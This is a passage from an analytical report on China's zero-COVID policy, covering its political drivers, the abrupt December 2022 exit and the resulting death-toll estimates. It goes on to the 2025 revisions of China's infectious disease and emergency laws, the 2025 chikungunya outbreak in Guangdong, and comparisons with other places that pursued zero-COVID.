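Politics helps explain why nobody in power prepared a third option. State media had presented the policy as Xi's own since 2020, when Xinhua called him the "commander-in-chief" of the fight against the virus. A Xinhua article of 28 March 2022 credited him with setting the dynamic clearing policy and personally directing the work. Lau, in *'Stick to zero-Covid'*, thought the article was meant to end talk of living with the virus. Mark and Schuman argue that the Party had tied its credibility to zero-COVID, so each outbreak looked like a failure of its rule. Any change was therefore politically risky. If many people died after reopening, the leadership would be to blame, and if few died, people in Shanghai might ask why they had gone hungry.

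The 20th Party Congress, at which Xi would begin a third term as leader, was due in the autumn. Kewalramani thought the leadership feared that a health crisis would turn into social unrest just before it, and in August he predicted that the definition of zero would loosen further afterwards. Officials did ease the rules in November. The timing fits his explanation, but the congress can explain only why the leaders did not want to open before October. It gave them no reason to neglect vaccination, which would have made a later opening safer for them too. A weak economy was also awkward for the leaders going into a congress, which gave them a reason to relax the rules sooner.

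The claim that China had outperformed the West may have done more lasting damage. It had some basis, since China's death rate was far below the American one even after allowing for missed deaths. Xi told the Standing Committee in March that the results showed the advantages of Party leadership and the socialist system, according to CSIS's *Convening of the Standing Committee of the Political Bureau* (2022). The Party's newspaper went further and described living with the virus as contempt for science and irresponsibility towards people's lives. After that, the leadership could hardly adopt even a careful version of that approach without seeming to admit that other countries had been right. Pride in China's record may also have made it harder to buy foreign vaccines, though the published evidence does not settle this.

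Experts who might have argued for a planned exit had good reason to keep quiet. Wu Fan's self-criticism was one warning, and officials overruled the doctors who recommended isolation at home. According to China Policy's *Politburo insists COVID-policy cannot be questioned* (2022), the authorities also silenced Hong Hao, chief strategist at the investment bank BOCOM International, over his gloomy economic forecasts, and he lost his job. Local officials were unlikely to argue for an exit either, because their careers depended on stopping outbreaks.

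Some technical debate continued. The Fudan team published its model in an international journal on 10 May, five days after the Standing Committee's order, and wrote that it was "questionable" whether and for how long the policy could last. So the leadership had access to a workable plan for opening, drawn up by scientists in Shanghai, which was then under lockdown. But an official who promoted that plan inside the government would have had to say that zero-COVID was going to end, and the Standing Committee had just told officials to fight people who questioned the policy.

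## How zero-COVID ended and what the exit cost

The 20th Party Congress closed on 22 October 2022, and on 10 November the Politburo Standing Committee approved twenty measures that loosened zero-COVID. On 7 December the government abandoned most of what remained. The great majority of China's 1.4 billion people caught the virus within weeks. Officials counted about 81,000 hospital deaths, but most estimates of the full national toll fall between 0.7 and 1.9 million.

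### Twenty measures and a denial

The National Health Commission published the measures on 11 November. According to the translation in *Full Text & Analysis*, from Pekingnology, a newsletter on Chinese policy, close contacts would spend five days in a quarantine centre and three at home, instead of seven in a centre and three of monitoring at home. Officials would stop tracing the contacts of contacts. A "high-risk area" would normally be a single building or part of one, and would reopen after five days without a new infection. Local governments were not to test whole districts unless they had lost track of how the virus was spreading or it had been spreading for a long time. Four of the measures concerned hospital beds, boosters, stocks of medicine and lists of vulnerable people.

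The notice said the changes were not relaxation, opening up or "lying flat", a scornful term for giving in to the virus, and told officials to correct anyone who described them that way. It ordered local governments to avoid both carelessness and excessive controls, and to set up task forces to stop each level of government from imposing stricter rules than the level above. Pekingnology noted that the notice banned "arbitrary" lockdowns without defining them, and suggested that officials might now err on the side of leniency.

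In practice, local governments both loosened and tightened controls. Shijiazhuang closed many of its testing stations within days, then asked people in much of the city to stay at home for a new round of mass testing. On 21 November the State Council's COVID-19 task force issued four more documents to explain the twenty measures, according to Global Times' *China details rules on COVID testing, home quarantine* (2022). A day later it was still promising that zero-COVID would not change. That week Hu Xiang, a disease control official, said that teams were helping local governments carry out the twenty measures, and also called for more decisive action against outbreaks, China Daily reported. The country recorded 28,883 local infections on 22 November, about nine-tenths of them without symptoms.

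### The fire, the protests and the change of language

On 24 November a fire in a block of flats killed ten people in Urumqi, the capital of Xinjiang, where many residents had been under lockdown for more than three months. Many people believed that barriers against the virus had trapped the victims and delayed the fire engines, which officials denied. Protests began in the city the next day and spread to Shanghai, Beijing and elsewhere over the weekend. Demonstrators held up blank sheets of paper to represent what they could not say.

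Asia Times' *How China fell into its zero Covid trap* (2022) reports that tens of thousands of people protested on 27 and 28 November, in major cities and on some 75 university campuses. Workers at an iPhone factory in Zhengzhou had already clashed with police. In *The Sudden End of Zero-Covid* (2023), the political scientist Minxin Pei calls the protests the first nationwide ones in more than three decades, although he doubts that the crowds were very large.

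Official language changed within days. On 27 November a front-page commentary in the *People's Daily* promised to maintain dynamic clearing "unswervingly". It was signed Zhong Yin, a pen name that sounds like "voice of the centre" and that the paper reserves for the leadership's most authoritative messages. A second Zhong Yin commentary the next day did not mention dynamic clearing. On 30 November Vice Premier Sun Chunlan, who had enforced Shanghai's strict quarantine rules, spoke of a "new situation" and "new tasks".

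Pei infers that Xi decided to end the policy at an unannounced meeting of the Standing Committee on Sunday 27 November. Besides the two commentaries, he cites a 28 November meeting at which the domestic security chiefs called for a crackdown on "hostile forces", and a press release from Lin'an, a district of Hangzhou whose Party leaders met on 2 December to study an undated Standing Committee meeting. The press release used Sun's new wording. Pei's argument is ingenious but circumstantial. The Lin'an leaders might have been studying the 10 November meeting three weeks late. Still, the national leadership must have changed its mind between 22 and 30 November, and an emergency meeting in that week is likely.

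### Ten measures and a new legal category

On 7 December the State Council's task force issued ten new measures, which Shenzhen Daily's *COVID response optimized with 10 new measures* (2022) presented as a further "optimization". Infected people could now isolate at home, contact tracing stopped, and most testing became voluntary. European Chamber's *Latest Measures for Optimising Epidemic Prevention and Control* (2022) advised foreign companies that the earlier twenty measures and the previous control plan remained valid alongside the ten measures, and that the newest took precedence where they conflicted.

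Laboratory tests fell from 150 million on 9 December 2022 to 7.5 million on 1 January 2023, according to China CDC's *COVID-19 Clinical and Surveillance Data*. The government also changed the disease's Chinese name from "novel coronavirus pneumonia" to "novel coronavirus infection", according to Xinhua's *China enters new phase of COVID response* (2023). On 8 January 2023, the government ended the Class A controls that had applied since January 2020 and began to manage COVID-19 as an ordinary Class B disease.

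"Optimise and adjust" (优化调整) became the standard phrase for the exit from zero-COVID. China Media Project's *Optimization, another word for messy* (2023) describes how state media used it to present the sudden dismantling of the policy as a skilful adjustment, while the leadership played down shortages of medicine.

### Was the virus already out of control?

Infections were rising before the government relaxed any controls. *Swift and extensive Omicron outbreak in China* (Goldberg, Lin and colleagues, 2023) used official counts from 28 October to 11 November, when most people still had to take a test every few days, to estimate that infections were doubling every 4.7 days. Each case infected about 1.6 others, compared with 3.1 after the controls ended. So the controls were preventing about half of transmission (56 percent by the study's own calculation), but they needed to prevent 68 percent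 to stop infections from rising.

This reproduction number is much lower than the 8 or 9 given earlier for Omicron, partly because Goldberg and colleagues assume that only 3.3 days pass between one infection and the next. With a longer interval, the same growth would imply a higher number.

The official counts may exaggerate the speed of the rise. Reported infections had fallen between 15 and 28 October, around the Party Congress. Pei suggests that either local governments tightened restrictions for the Congress or the National Health Commission underreported infections. If the commission held cases back, some of the growth in early November came from delayed reporting. But that could hardly explain a rise that continued for another month.

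The effect of the twenty measures is harder to estimate. Goldberg and colleagues estimate that infections doubled every 4.2 days from 11 November to 7 December. At that rate, infections would have grown about 73-fold over the 26 days, compared with 46-fold at the earlier rate. They estimate that there were about one million new infections on 7 December. On these figures, there would still have been hundreds of thousands a day by then without the relaxation. But they had no reliable data for those four weeks and assumed that the virus spread at least as fast as before.

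Leung, Lau and colleagues (2023), in *Estimating the transmission dynamics of SARS-CoV-2 Omicron BF.7 in Beijing*, place the fastest spread earlier. They estimate that each case in Beijing was infecting 3.44 others by 18 November and that new infections there peaked on 11 December. Goldberg and colleagues object that the study used the number of underground passengers to measure contact between people, although much transmission happens at home. The criticism is fair, but China CDC's data also show positive tests peaking in Beijing on 14 December, eight days before the national peak. Since Beijing's outbreak peaked within about a week of the ten measures, much of its growth must have happened before them.

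The evidence therefore favours the view that the existing controls had failed, but that alone did not force the government to open. A lockdown on the scale of Shanghai's had stopped Omicron in the spring, and the leaders could have tried the same in many cities at once. They decided against it for economic and political reasons.

### Money, business and the protests

Local governments paid for most of the testing and quarantine. Pei reports that from January to August 2022 they took in 7.4 trillion yuan and spent 14.4 trillion, while their income from land sales and similar sources fell by nearly 27 percent. Central government transfers normally cover much of that gap, so the trend matters more than the gap. Revenue had been growing in 21 provinces before March but fell after the spring lockdowns.

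To estimate the direct cost of zero-COVID, Pei compares the growth of health spending in 2022, nearly 18 percent, with average growth of 5.7 percent in four other areas. The extra growth amounts to about 229 billion yuan, or $33 billion. That is less than 1 percent of the year's public spending of 26 trillion yuan, though Pei calls the cost of the policy prohibitive. The lost growth and tax revenue did more damage. The economy barely grew in the second quarter, and a monthly survey of manufacturers showed four months of contraction from August. Exhausted budgets were a good reason to want to end the policy in the winter of 2022, but the finances did not change suddenly in the last week of November.

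The twenty measures offer some evidence of pressure from business. They ended the rule that suspended airline routes after infected passengers arrived, let important business visitors skip quarantine if they stayed inside a closed "bubble", and forbade local officials to stop production without good reason. Companies had wanted all three changes. But these concessions came on 11 November, while zero-COVID was still in force, and the published evidence does not connect business lobbying with the decision to drop it.

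The protests fit the date of the reversal best, but accounts differ on how they mattered. In the South China Morning Post's *How political and economic pressure led to Beijing’s abrupt U-turn on zero-Covid*, Deng Yuwen, a former deputy editor of the Central Party School's newspaper, said they were a major factor in speeding up the relaxation. The Diplomat's *China exploiting the White Paper protests to revoke the zero COVID policy* (2023) argues that the leadership used them as an opportunity to end the policy, and notes that the police do not appear to have detained most of those who took part. Pei considers the protests secondary. He thinks the leaders were already moving towards a gradual exit and could have crushed the protests, but chose to limit their losses by ending the policy at once.

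The official account omits the protests. A later Xinhua timeline, described by The Spectator Australia, dates the change to the Standing Committee's meeting of 10 November. The relaxation did start then, two weeks before the fire, and the measures on beds, boosters and drugs look like early preparations for opening. But a government that planned to open in December would hardly have spent November telling its officials that it was not opening. Xinhua's *Standing Committee of Political Bureau of CPC Central Committee discusses optimizing COVID-19* (2022) reports that the committee stressed China's large vulnerable population and insufficient medical resources, which were reasons to go slowly.

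The most likely explanation combines these causes. After the congress, the leadership wanted a less burdensome form of zero-COVID and perhaps a slow exit from it. The virus was spreading too fast for the looser form to work, and the protests made a return to hard lockdowns much more dangerous. Because the protests and the record case numbers came in the same week, the evidence cannot show which mattered more.

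### How many people caught the virus

On 20 December China officially reported about 3,000 cases. The National Health Commission internally estimated close to 37 million for the same day, according to leaked meeting notes described by The Hindu. The notes put infections from 1 to 20 December at about 250 million, or 18 percent of the population.

Goldberg and colleagues estimate that 97 percent of people caught the virus in December, with infections doubling every 1.6 days after the ten measures. The estimate rests largely on an online survey of 47,897 people that a government-linked website ran on 26 December. In the survey, 42.5 percent said they were ill with COVID-19 and 29.2 percent said they had recovered, so about 72 percent thought they had already caught it, and the rest of the 97 percent comes from the team's model. When the team allowed for unrepresentative answers and for people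 with few contacts, the estimate stayed above 90 percent.

Other figures are lower. Wu Zunyou, China CDC's chief epidemiologist, put the share infected at about 80 percent by mid-January, and a smaller survey found 82 percent by February. Du and colleagues took a figure of roughly 90 percent from China CDC's regular tests of 420,000 people, but China CDC said these data could not give a cumulative total because the same person might test positive more than once. Whether the share was closer to 80 or 97 percent, China had avoided large epidemics for almost three years and then had nearly all of its infections in about six weeks.

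### How many people died

The government reported 59,938 deaths between 8 December and 12 January, and about 81,000 by 30 January. It counted only people who died in hospital, and left out patients who were never tested.

Fung, Liang and colleagues (2026) reviewed the published studies of excess deaths from all causes in *Excess mortality in Mainland China*. Two of the studies used official death registers from parts of Shanghai. In a town of 66,703 people, 317 died in December and January, 154 percent more than the 125 the researchers expected. In a larger district, 20,990 people died between 7 December and 23 February, 174 percent more than the expected 7,651.

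For the country as a whole, researchers had no registers and used substitutes:

| Source | Method | Population and period | Estimated deaths (range) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Huang, Li and Yin (2023), in *Inferring China’s excess mortality during the COVID-19 pandemic* | Online searches about mourning and funerals | All ages, December to February | 713,000 |
| Raphson and Lipsitch (2024), in *Estimated excess deaths due to COVID-19 among the urban population* | Obituaries of senior members of the Chinese Academy of Engineering | Urban residents, December and January | 917,000 (425,000 to 1.45 million) |
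| Family survey reviewed by Fung and colleagues | Deaths that respondents reported in their families | National, December and January | 1.35 million |
| *Excess All-Cause Mortality in China After Ending the Zero COVID Policy* | University obituaries and online searches | Aged 30 and over, December and January | 1.87 million (0.71 to 4.43 million) |
| Du and colleagues | Model of infections and death rates | Deaths from COVID-19 only | 1.41 million (1.14 to 1.73 million) |

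The highest of these estimates started from 203 obituaries of current and retired staff at two universities in Beijing and one in Harbin. In December, deaths at the Beijing universities were five times the expected number. Searches for words such as "crematorium" on Baidu, China's main search engine, had risen in step with these deaths. The researchers assumed the same relationship held everywhere. They used each province's searches to estimate how far its death rate had risen, then multiplied that increase by the number of deaths normally expected there.

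The study relies on a long series of inferences from a small number of deaths. Retired academics are older than the general population but also richer and better cared for, so the bias could go either way. People may also have searched for crematoria because they had read about the queues outside them. However, the study's estimate for Shanghai, an increase of 176 percent, is very close to the figure from the two sets of registers. This is encouraging evidence that the method works in a rich city, but not much evidence that it works in rural provinces.

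### Why the estimates differ

Fung and colleagues emphasise the baseline, the number of deaths expected in normal times. A higher baseline lowers the estimate of excess deaths if a study subtracts it from total deaths, but raises the estimate if the study multiplies it by a percentage increase. Huang, Li and Yin expected 2.2 million deaths, compared with about 1.3 million in the study that found 1.87 million excess deaths, but most of that gap arises because they also included February.

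The estimates differ most in how sharply deaths rose. Even if all 713,000 excess deaths had occurred in December and January, the increase would have been only 47 percent on Huang, Li and Yin's baseline. The estimated increase was 144 percent in the university study and 100 percent in the family survey. The survey estimate is also uncertain because it rests on only about 50 deaths among people aged 60 or over in the two months, compared with about 24 expected. Fung and colleagues judged all of the national studies to be at high risk of bias.

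Models based on infections have a different weakness. They need a death rate for each age group, and researchers had to borrow those rates from places such as Hong Kong and South Korea. One team's main scenario gave only 153,000 to 249,000 deaths. *Sex- and age-specific differences in excess mortality in China* reports that the team's range rose to 620,000 to 987,000 if everyone caught the virus, which is much closer to what happened.

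Using official yearbooks, that study also finds fewer deaths than its baseline after adjusting for age and sex. This is weak evidence against a large toll. Annual figures split a short wave between two years. The study also compares them with 2015 to 2019, although it notes that death rates at each age had been falling for a decade. A baseline that ignores that decline is too high and hides some of the excess deaths.

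A death toll of one to two million fits most of the evidence, including the Shanghai registers. The lowest national estimate is possible, but the official figure of 81,000 is far too low to be the full toll.

### What an orderly exit would have needed

Pei found little sign that the government had taken even basic steps to prepare during 2022. Officials had reason to avoid them, because a mayor who stocked fever medicine or added beds might have seemed to doubt zero-COVID. These were the main gaps:

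- Boosters for older people. The twenty measures called for a faster campaign, but the ten measures followed 26 days later. Of the 1.41 million deaths that Du and colleagues estimated, about 800,000 were among people aged 80 or over, according to CIDRAP's *Study estimates 1.4 million deaths shortly after zero COVID ended in China*.
- Antivirals. The government ordered local authorities to build up stocks only in November. In January it left Paxlovid, Pfizer's antiviral, out of the national insurance scheme, which put it beyond the reach of many patients.
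- Fever medicine. Pharmacies ran short of ordinary drugs, which manufacturers could have produced in advance at little cost.
- A better season. The notice of 11 November itself warned that winter would help the virus to spread. By then, though, waiting until spring would have required severe lockdowns. An opening in the summer, after a vaccination drive, would have been easier.
- A public explanation. People remembered the deaths in Wuhan and were used to going to large hospitals for any illness. They needed to hear in advance who should stay at home and who should seek care. Officials could not tell them while they were also denying that the country would open.

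The speed of the wave made each of these gaps worse. Fever clinics received 2.87 million visits on 23 December alone, and on 5 January hospitals held 1.63 million patients with COVID-19. Global Voices' *China faces a rough road ahead for ending its zero-COVID policies* (2022) noted that the loosening began in big cities, which had better hospitals, but expected the virus to reach poorer regions quickly. China CDC's figures show that it did, with positive tests peaking in Beijing on 14 December and in almost every other province between 21 and 28 December. In 2020 the rest of the country had sent 42,600 medical workers to Hubei, but in December 2022 no province had staff to spare.

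Goldberg and colleagues point out that masks, limits on gatherings and a slower removal of the rules could have spread the same infections over a longer period. This would have been difficult with infections doubling every four days, but the government did not seriously try.

### The "decisive victory"

Xi said very little in public about the reopening as it happened. In his New Year address he defended the government's record and said it was normal for people to hold different views. On 16 February 2023 the Standing Committee declared a "major and decisive victory" and "a miracle in human history", according to Xinhua's *China achieves major, decisive victory in COVID response* (2023). The committee said that more than 200 million people had received medical care, that hospitals had treated nearly 800,000 severe cases, and that China's death rate was the lowest in the world. It also asked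 officials to fix the gaps seen in December by vaccinating more older people and ending shortages of medicine and equipment.

The official defence is that zero-COVID bought time until the virus was milder and people had vaccines. *Using an influenza surveillance system to estimate the number of SARS-CoV-2 infections*, a study of Beijing, repeats this defence, citing high vaccine coverage and a virus that spread more easily but was less virulent. The defence has some merit. If about 1.4 million people died out of some 1.3 billion infected, the virus killed roughly 0.1 percent of them, compared with about 0.6 percent in Wuhan. Even 1.87 million deaths would be about 1,330 per million people, a lower rate than the United States had reached by May 2021. Huang, Li and Yin also estimate that deaths from January 2020 to November 2022 were 1.48 million below the expected number, more than their figure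 for deaths in the exit wave.

The defence is much weaker for 2022. Omicron was already milder than Delta in March, when Xi told the country to persevere, and in May, when the Standing Committee refused to relax controls. By December, according to a source quoted by the South China Morning Post, Xi was describing a new subvariant as more "flu-like". The Fudan model had forecast 1.55 million deaths if China opened unprepared in the spring, and the winter wave probably killed about as many people.

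## What China changed in its emergency system afterwards

In 2025 China's legislature rewrote the infectious diseases law and passed a new law on public health emergencies. Both laws address the failures in Wuhan more than five years earlier. They make it easier for a doctor to report an unknown disease and for a local government to act on the report, but political leaders still decide when to formally warn the public.

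### A repair agenda that waited for zero-COVID to end

Xi Jinping set the agenda at two meetings in February 2020. Yang notes that Xi admitted to confusion in some places, where officials had reversed their own orders within a day. His remedy was to "shore up weak links, plug institutional loopholes, and strengthen weak capacities". He wanted new laws, a unified command and more use of big data and AI to track epidemics. The agenda did not address the political incentives that Yang blames for the silence in Wuhan.

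The legislature planned to write or revise 17 laws by the end of 2021 and 13 more after that. A May 2020 government plan covered disease control centres and hospitals. Officials began with what they could build quickly, such as laboratories and treatment sites. The main legal changes took much longer. The dates below come from Yang.

| Date | Step |
|---|---|
| February 2020 | The legislature bans the eating of most land-based wild animals |
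| October 2020 | It passes the Biosecurity Law; the National Health Commission publishes a draft of the revised Infectious Diseases Law |
| May 2021 | The government unveils a new disease-control administration |
| July 2023 | The State Council approves the infectious diseases draft in principle |
| 30 April 2025 | The legislature passes the revised Infectious Diseases Law, in force from 1 September |
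| 12 September 2025 | It passes the Public Health Emergency Response Law, in force from 1 November |

The Biosecurity Law came quickly because legislators had begun work on it before the pandemic. It made biosecurity part of national security, under Party leadership, and covered laboratories and genetic resources as well as epidemics. It also required better surveillance and early warning, but only in general terms.

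The October 2020 draft was more specific. It would have protected people who lawfully reported a disease and prohibited interference with their reports, but these rules took another four and a half years to become law. According to Yang, the delay occurred because officials were still changing the COVID-19 policy that the law was supposed to codify, and because the leadership was busy with zero-COVID and the Party Congress. He adds that zero-COVID drew its legitimacy from success, which made the first weeks in Wuhan awkward to discuss.

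The first reason explains the delay in settling lockdown powers well. It is less convincing for the delay in protecting doctors, because protecting them did not depend on how China handled later outbreaks. The legislature could pass a single urgent measure quickly when it wanted to, as it did when it banned eating wild animals within five weeks of the Wuhan lockdown.

In October 2023 Wang Hesheng, head of the disease-control administration, publicly told legislators that COVID-19 had exposed weaknesses in monitoring and early warning, treatment and emergency supplies. He also repeated Xi's formula about weak links and loopholes. Yang suspects that the revised law was delayed in its last months because China was also negotiating a global pandemic agreement. Negotiators finished that text two weeks before the law passed.

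The delay had one benefit, because a law passed in 2021 might well have included health codes, travel codes and mass testing. The 2023 draft did include them, but legislators later removed them, citing the need to balance epidemic control with social and economic life, according to the *April 2025* issue of a newsletter on China's legislature (Changhao, 2025). Changhao wonders whether this was a tacit admission that some restrictions had gone too far. Officials could still bring the measures back under a general clause that allows "other necessary measures".

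### A stronger disease-control administration

The National Disease Control and Prevention Administration took over disease control and health inspection from the National Health Commission. It has 170 administrative posts, sets surveillance policy and directs the professional work of local disease control centres. It should therefore have more authority than China CDC had in January 2020.

Zero-COVID slowed this reform too. Vice Premier Sun Chunlan told officials to keep working under the old arrangements during the transition. Hubei did not open its provincial bureau until May 2023, and it was September 2024 before national officials reported that bureaus existed at every level. The new administration still sits under the National Health Commission, which leads the response to an epidemic. Local governments still pay for most disease control in their areas, so a local centre depends for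 funding on the city leaders its work might embarrass.

The drills have improved. In 2019 officials practised for a disease arriving from abroad, but in 2024 the administration asked local authorities to prioritise drills for clusters of pneumonia of unknown cause.

### What the enacted laws provide

**Acting before the cause is known.** In Wuhan, the strictest controls had to wait until the State Council classified the disease on 20 January. According to Yang, a draft of September 2024 would generally have put any new or unexplained disease in the highest class, Class A, from the start. The enacted Infectious Diseases Law is weaker, because Article 4 still requires the State Council to approve Class A measures for such a disease. Article 65 lets a county or city government use them before approval if it judges them truly necessary, but it must tell the government above it, which can cancel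 them at once.

This is still a real change, because with such a power Wuhan's government could have isolated patients and their contacts on 31 December 2019 without waiting for Beijing. But Wuhan's leaders did not want to raise the alarm, and Article 65 would not have required them to act. The State Council still decides whether to seal off a large city.

Letting local governments act early could also make excessive controls more likely. Article 17 therefore requires officials to match their measures to the danger, choose the less harmful option and adjust as conditions change. When they restrict movement or close businesses, they must announce the scope and duration and guarantee food, water and medical care. Residents can complain, but the measures stay in force in the meantime.

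The penalties do not match these duties. Both laws list punishments for governments that conceal an outbreak or fail to act, but neither lists excessive measures as an offence. Superiors could punish them only under general clauses on neglect of duty. Officials therefore still have more to fear from an outbreak than from a needless lockdown, as they did in 2022.

**Protection for those who report.** Under Article 51, nobody is legally liable for a report that turns out to be a false alarm, and Article 50 prohibits interference with reporting. The Public Health Emergency Response Law repeats both rules. Neither law makes good faith a condition of the protection, although ChinaTalk's *How China's Preparing for the Next Pandemic* criticises the protection because nobody has defined "good faith".

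The greater weakness is that the rule covers reports to the authorities but does not clearly cover messages to other doctors, like those Li Wenliang and Ai Fen sent. Article 111 lets officials fine a person up to 1,000 yuan for deliberately inventing or spreading false information about an epidemic. The word "deliberately" should protect an honest doctor, but the police in Wuhan treated Li's warning as a false claim, and officials would again make the first judgement.

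China added more routes for warnings. The revised law extends the two-hour reporting deadline to new and unexplained diseases. A hospital must file its report online, and the local disease control centre then has two hours to check it and pass it to local departments and the centre one level up. Those departments must immediately inform their own government, the departments one level up and the national authorities. Under the emergency law, a local government can also bypass its immediate superior when necessary.

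The emergency law also calls for monitoring outside hospitals, at schools, pharmacies, airports, food markets and sewage works. Surveillance rules issued in December 2025 add fever-clinic visits, online drug sales and public discussion to the signals monitored, according to Yang. A notice issued a month earlier directed provinces to take tips from the public through hotlines and WeChat. Members of the public must also report suspected emergencies immediately, according to Xinhua's *China adopts new law to enhance public health emergency response capacity* (2025).

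Many of these routes lead to the same local disease control centre or government, so they are less independent than they look. Hospitals may also continue to review cases internally before they report. The most promising change may be Article 44, which calls for systems that collect diagnoses and laboratory results automatically. If these systems work, reporting will not depend on doctors knowing the rules or hospital directors approving a form. They will also produce many false alarms, which local centres will need enough staff to check.

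The law promises rewards to people and institutions that promptly report a new or unexplained disease. In February 2026 the administration issued trial rules for paying them, according to Yang. A reward may persuade a busy doctor to report, but it will do less to persuade one who expects trouble from the hospital's leaders.

Under trial rules from July 2025, disease control centres at every level can advise the public about health risks. That could have helped in January 2020, when China CDC was waiting for permission to warn people. The government still decides whether to issue a formal warning, which centres and health departments can only recommend.

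### Chikungunya in Guangdong, 2025

The first large test came before either law was in force. On 8 July 2025 health workers in Foshan, a manufacturing city in Guangdong province, identified a case of chikungunya, and China's largest outbreak of the disease followed. Mosquitoes carry the virus from person to person. It causes fever and joint pain that can last for months, but it rarely kills.

*The 2025 Chikungunya Outbreak in Guangdong Province, China* (Remis, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026) describes two waves, the second after three tropical storms left standing water where mosquitoes could breed.

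| | Foshan | Jiangmen |
|---|---|---|
| First local case reported | 8 July | 16 July |
| Emergency response begins | 29 July | 19 September |
| Emergency response ends | 26 August | 24 October |
| Confirmed cases in 2025 | 8,948 | 10,035 |

Guangdong had 25,826 cases by early December, out of 29,497 in mainland China, and reported no deaths. *Epidemic features and potential impact of vaccine campaigns* gives a higher figure for Foshan, with 9,703 cases in July and August alone.

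Detection was faster than in the past. A primary care doctor noticed several patients with similar symptoms and reported them. *The outbreak, response, and reflections on the chikungunya fever epidemic* (Nama, Ma and colleagues, 2025) reports that the disease control centre learned of the outbreak 11 days after the first suspected case, compared with 30 days in a 2010 outbreak in Dongguan, also in Guangdong. But investigators later traced the earliest symptoms to 16 June, about three weeks before the centre learned of the outbreak.

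The centre knew by 8 July, but the authorities did not issue a risk warning until 15 July, when the city already had 478 confirmed cases. Nama and colleagues criticise this delay between early signals and action. The delay does not prove a cover-up, since officials may have needed time to confirm how far the virus had spread. After 15 July, the province published regular case counts, so people could follow the outbreak city by city.

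Some measures were familiar from zero-COVID. Foshan's hospitals admitted all chikungunya patients and kept them under mosquito nets until they tested negative or had stayed at least seven days, and people had to register their names to buy medicines for the symptoms, according to IBTimes UK's *Chikungunya Virus' Rising Cases Prompt Measures Similar To COVID-19 Crisis*. *Practices and insights from chikungunya prevention and Control in Guangdong, China, 2025* reports that the city designated 53 hospitals and prepared more than 3,600 isolation beds. Some patients had to stay in "quarantine zones", according to The Independent's *Drones, fines and elephant mosquitoes* (2025).

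Keeping mosquitoes away from patients makes medical sense, because a mosquito that bites an infected person can infect the next person it bites. Compulsory admission for a usually mild illness is harder to justify when a mosquito net at home might work as well. Medical Brief reported that officials also ordered travellers from Foshan to spend 14 days in home quarantine, but soon withdrew the order.

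Most of the effort went into killing mosquitoes. Workers released fish that eat larvae and used drones to find standing water, and households that failed to remove it faced fines, according to Gavi's *Larvae-eating fish and anti-mosquito drones* (2025). The published accounts describe no citywide lockdown or closed residential compounds, and confining people to their homes would have made little sense because mosquitoes live there too.

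Officials departed more clearly from zero-COVID in how they ended the measures. Foshan closed its emergency response after nine days with fewer than 50 new cases a day. Jiangmen closed its response once national and provincial experts found only sporadic transmission. Neither city waited for new cases to reach zero, and the province did not record a week without new cases until late December.

The effect of the emergency response is less clear. Daily cases in Foshan peaked at 536 on 21 July, eight days before the city activated its response. Earlier mosquito control may have helped bring cases down, and the response may have sped up the decline. In mid-August, *Chikungunya battle requires long-term vigilance, say experts* (Wang and Qiu, 2025) reported that Guangdong had the outbreak under control. Five weeks later, Jiangmen's weekly case count jumped from 26 to 2,238. Jiangmen activated its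 emergency response that week, when the revised Infectious Diseases Law was already in force.

Still, chikungunya was a poor test of the new rules. Doctors knew the virus, it had come from abroad, and it was not killing people, so officials had less reason to hide it or to fear the worst. Guangdong also has long experience with dengue, which the same mosquitoes spread.

China began managing chikungunya as a Class B disease on 1 April 2026. In July, a China CDC researcher warned that the risk of local outbreaks from imported cases was rising, and a new control plan required affected areas to keep outbreaks small, The Beijing News reported. In August, China CDC listed chikungunya, Ebola and mpox among the diseases to watch for, according to the Hong Kong China News Agency. Neither announcement included case numbers.

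### Learning without an inquiry

Yang thinks, with reservations, that China would handle the next new disease better. He expects the largest gains in the middle and later phases of an outbreak, once leaders have accepted that it is serious. The first days remain the hardest, because new laws cannot remove the career risks of reporting bad news. ChinaTalk is more sceptical. It grades the country's preparedness C+, up from the D it would have given before COVID-19, but gives early reporting only C-.

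Foshan offers some support for both views. The doctor reported early, but officials were slower to decide what to tell the public. The comparison with 2010 spans 15 years, so the reforms after COVID-19 cannot fully explain the faster report. I think China did learn from COVID-19, especially about acting on an unexplained disease, but the changes are weakest in the areas where Wuhan's failure was most political.

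China has not held a public inquiry into that failure. An inquiry could have investigated why national bulletins showed no new cases for almost two weeks in January 2020, and why the government prepared so little for the end of zero-COVID. The leadership may have answers from internal investigations, but doctors and local officials cannot learn from unpublished findings. China also does not take part in the Joint External Evaluations, in which independent foreign experts assess a country's health security.

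Under Article 50 of the emergency law, the local government in charge must review its response after an emergency and report to the government one level up. It does not have to publish the review. The article places no similar duty on the central government, although the central government had stopped laboratories from publishing in January 2020.

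## How much of the outcome the doctrine explains

In 2020 and 2021, New Zealand, Australia, Singapore, Taiwan and Hong Kong also tried to stop nearly every outbreak. None of their governments followed bottom-line thinking, although the Hong Kong government answers to Beijing. Leaders did not need the doctrine to choose zero-COVID, so any influence it had should show in what mainland China did differently.

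### The same policy in five other places

Singapore announced in June 2021 that it would phase out zero-COVID as vaccination progressed, according to Think Global Health. *The shift of percent excess mortality* (Cao, Li and colleagues, 2023) dates the change itself to August 2021, and Australia and New Zealand followed by the end of the year. Taiwan's health minister, Chen Shih-chung, announced a new aim of "harm mitigation" on 7 April 2022, as the journalist William Yang (2022) reported in *Concerns mount as Taiwan abandons 'zero-COVID'*. Hong Kong had no planned exit before Omicron broke through its controls in early 2022.

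The table gives official COVID-19 deaths per million people on the worst days of each place's first large wave, and the rise in deaths from all causes during that wave. For mainland China, it uses the estimates discussed earlier because the official count is useless for this purpose.

| Place | Exit | Vaccination around that time | Peak daily deaths per million | Deaths above the expected number |
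|---|---|---|---|---|
| Singapore | August 2021 | Most older people | 2 to 3 | 24% |
| Australia | 11 October 2021 | Most of the population | 3 | 40% |
| New Zealand | 3 December 2021 | 95% of people aged 60 or over | 2 | 9% |
| Taiwan | 7 April 2022 | 71% of people over 75 | 8 | 44% at the peak |
| Hong Kong | None before the wave | 49% of people aged 60 or over, 18% aged 80 or over | 38 | 71% |
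| Mainland China | December 2022 | 84.5% of older people (July) | 12 to 23 on average over two months | 47% to 144% |

The Australian figure in the last column is probably too high. Cao and colleagues compared 2022 with a simple average of 2016 to 2019, which does not account for population growth and ageing. Australia's reported deaths peaked at about a twelfth of Hong Kong's rate, so its wave is very unlikely to have been more than half as severe as Hong Kong's. The 44 percent peak for Taiwan comes from *Changes in all-cause and cause-specific excess mortality*, which puts Hong Kong's peak at 169 percent.

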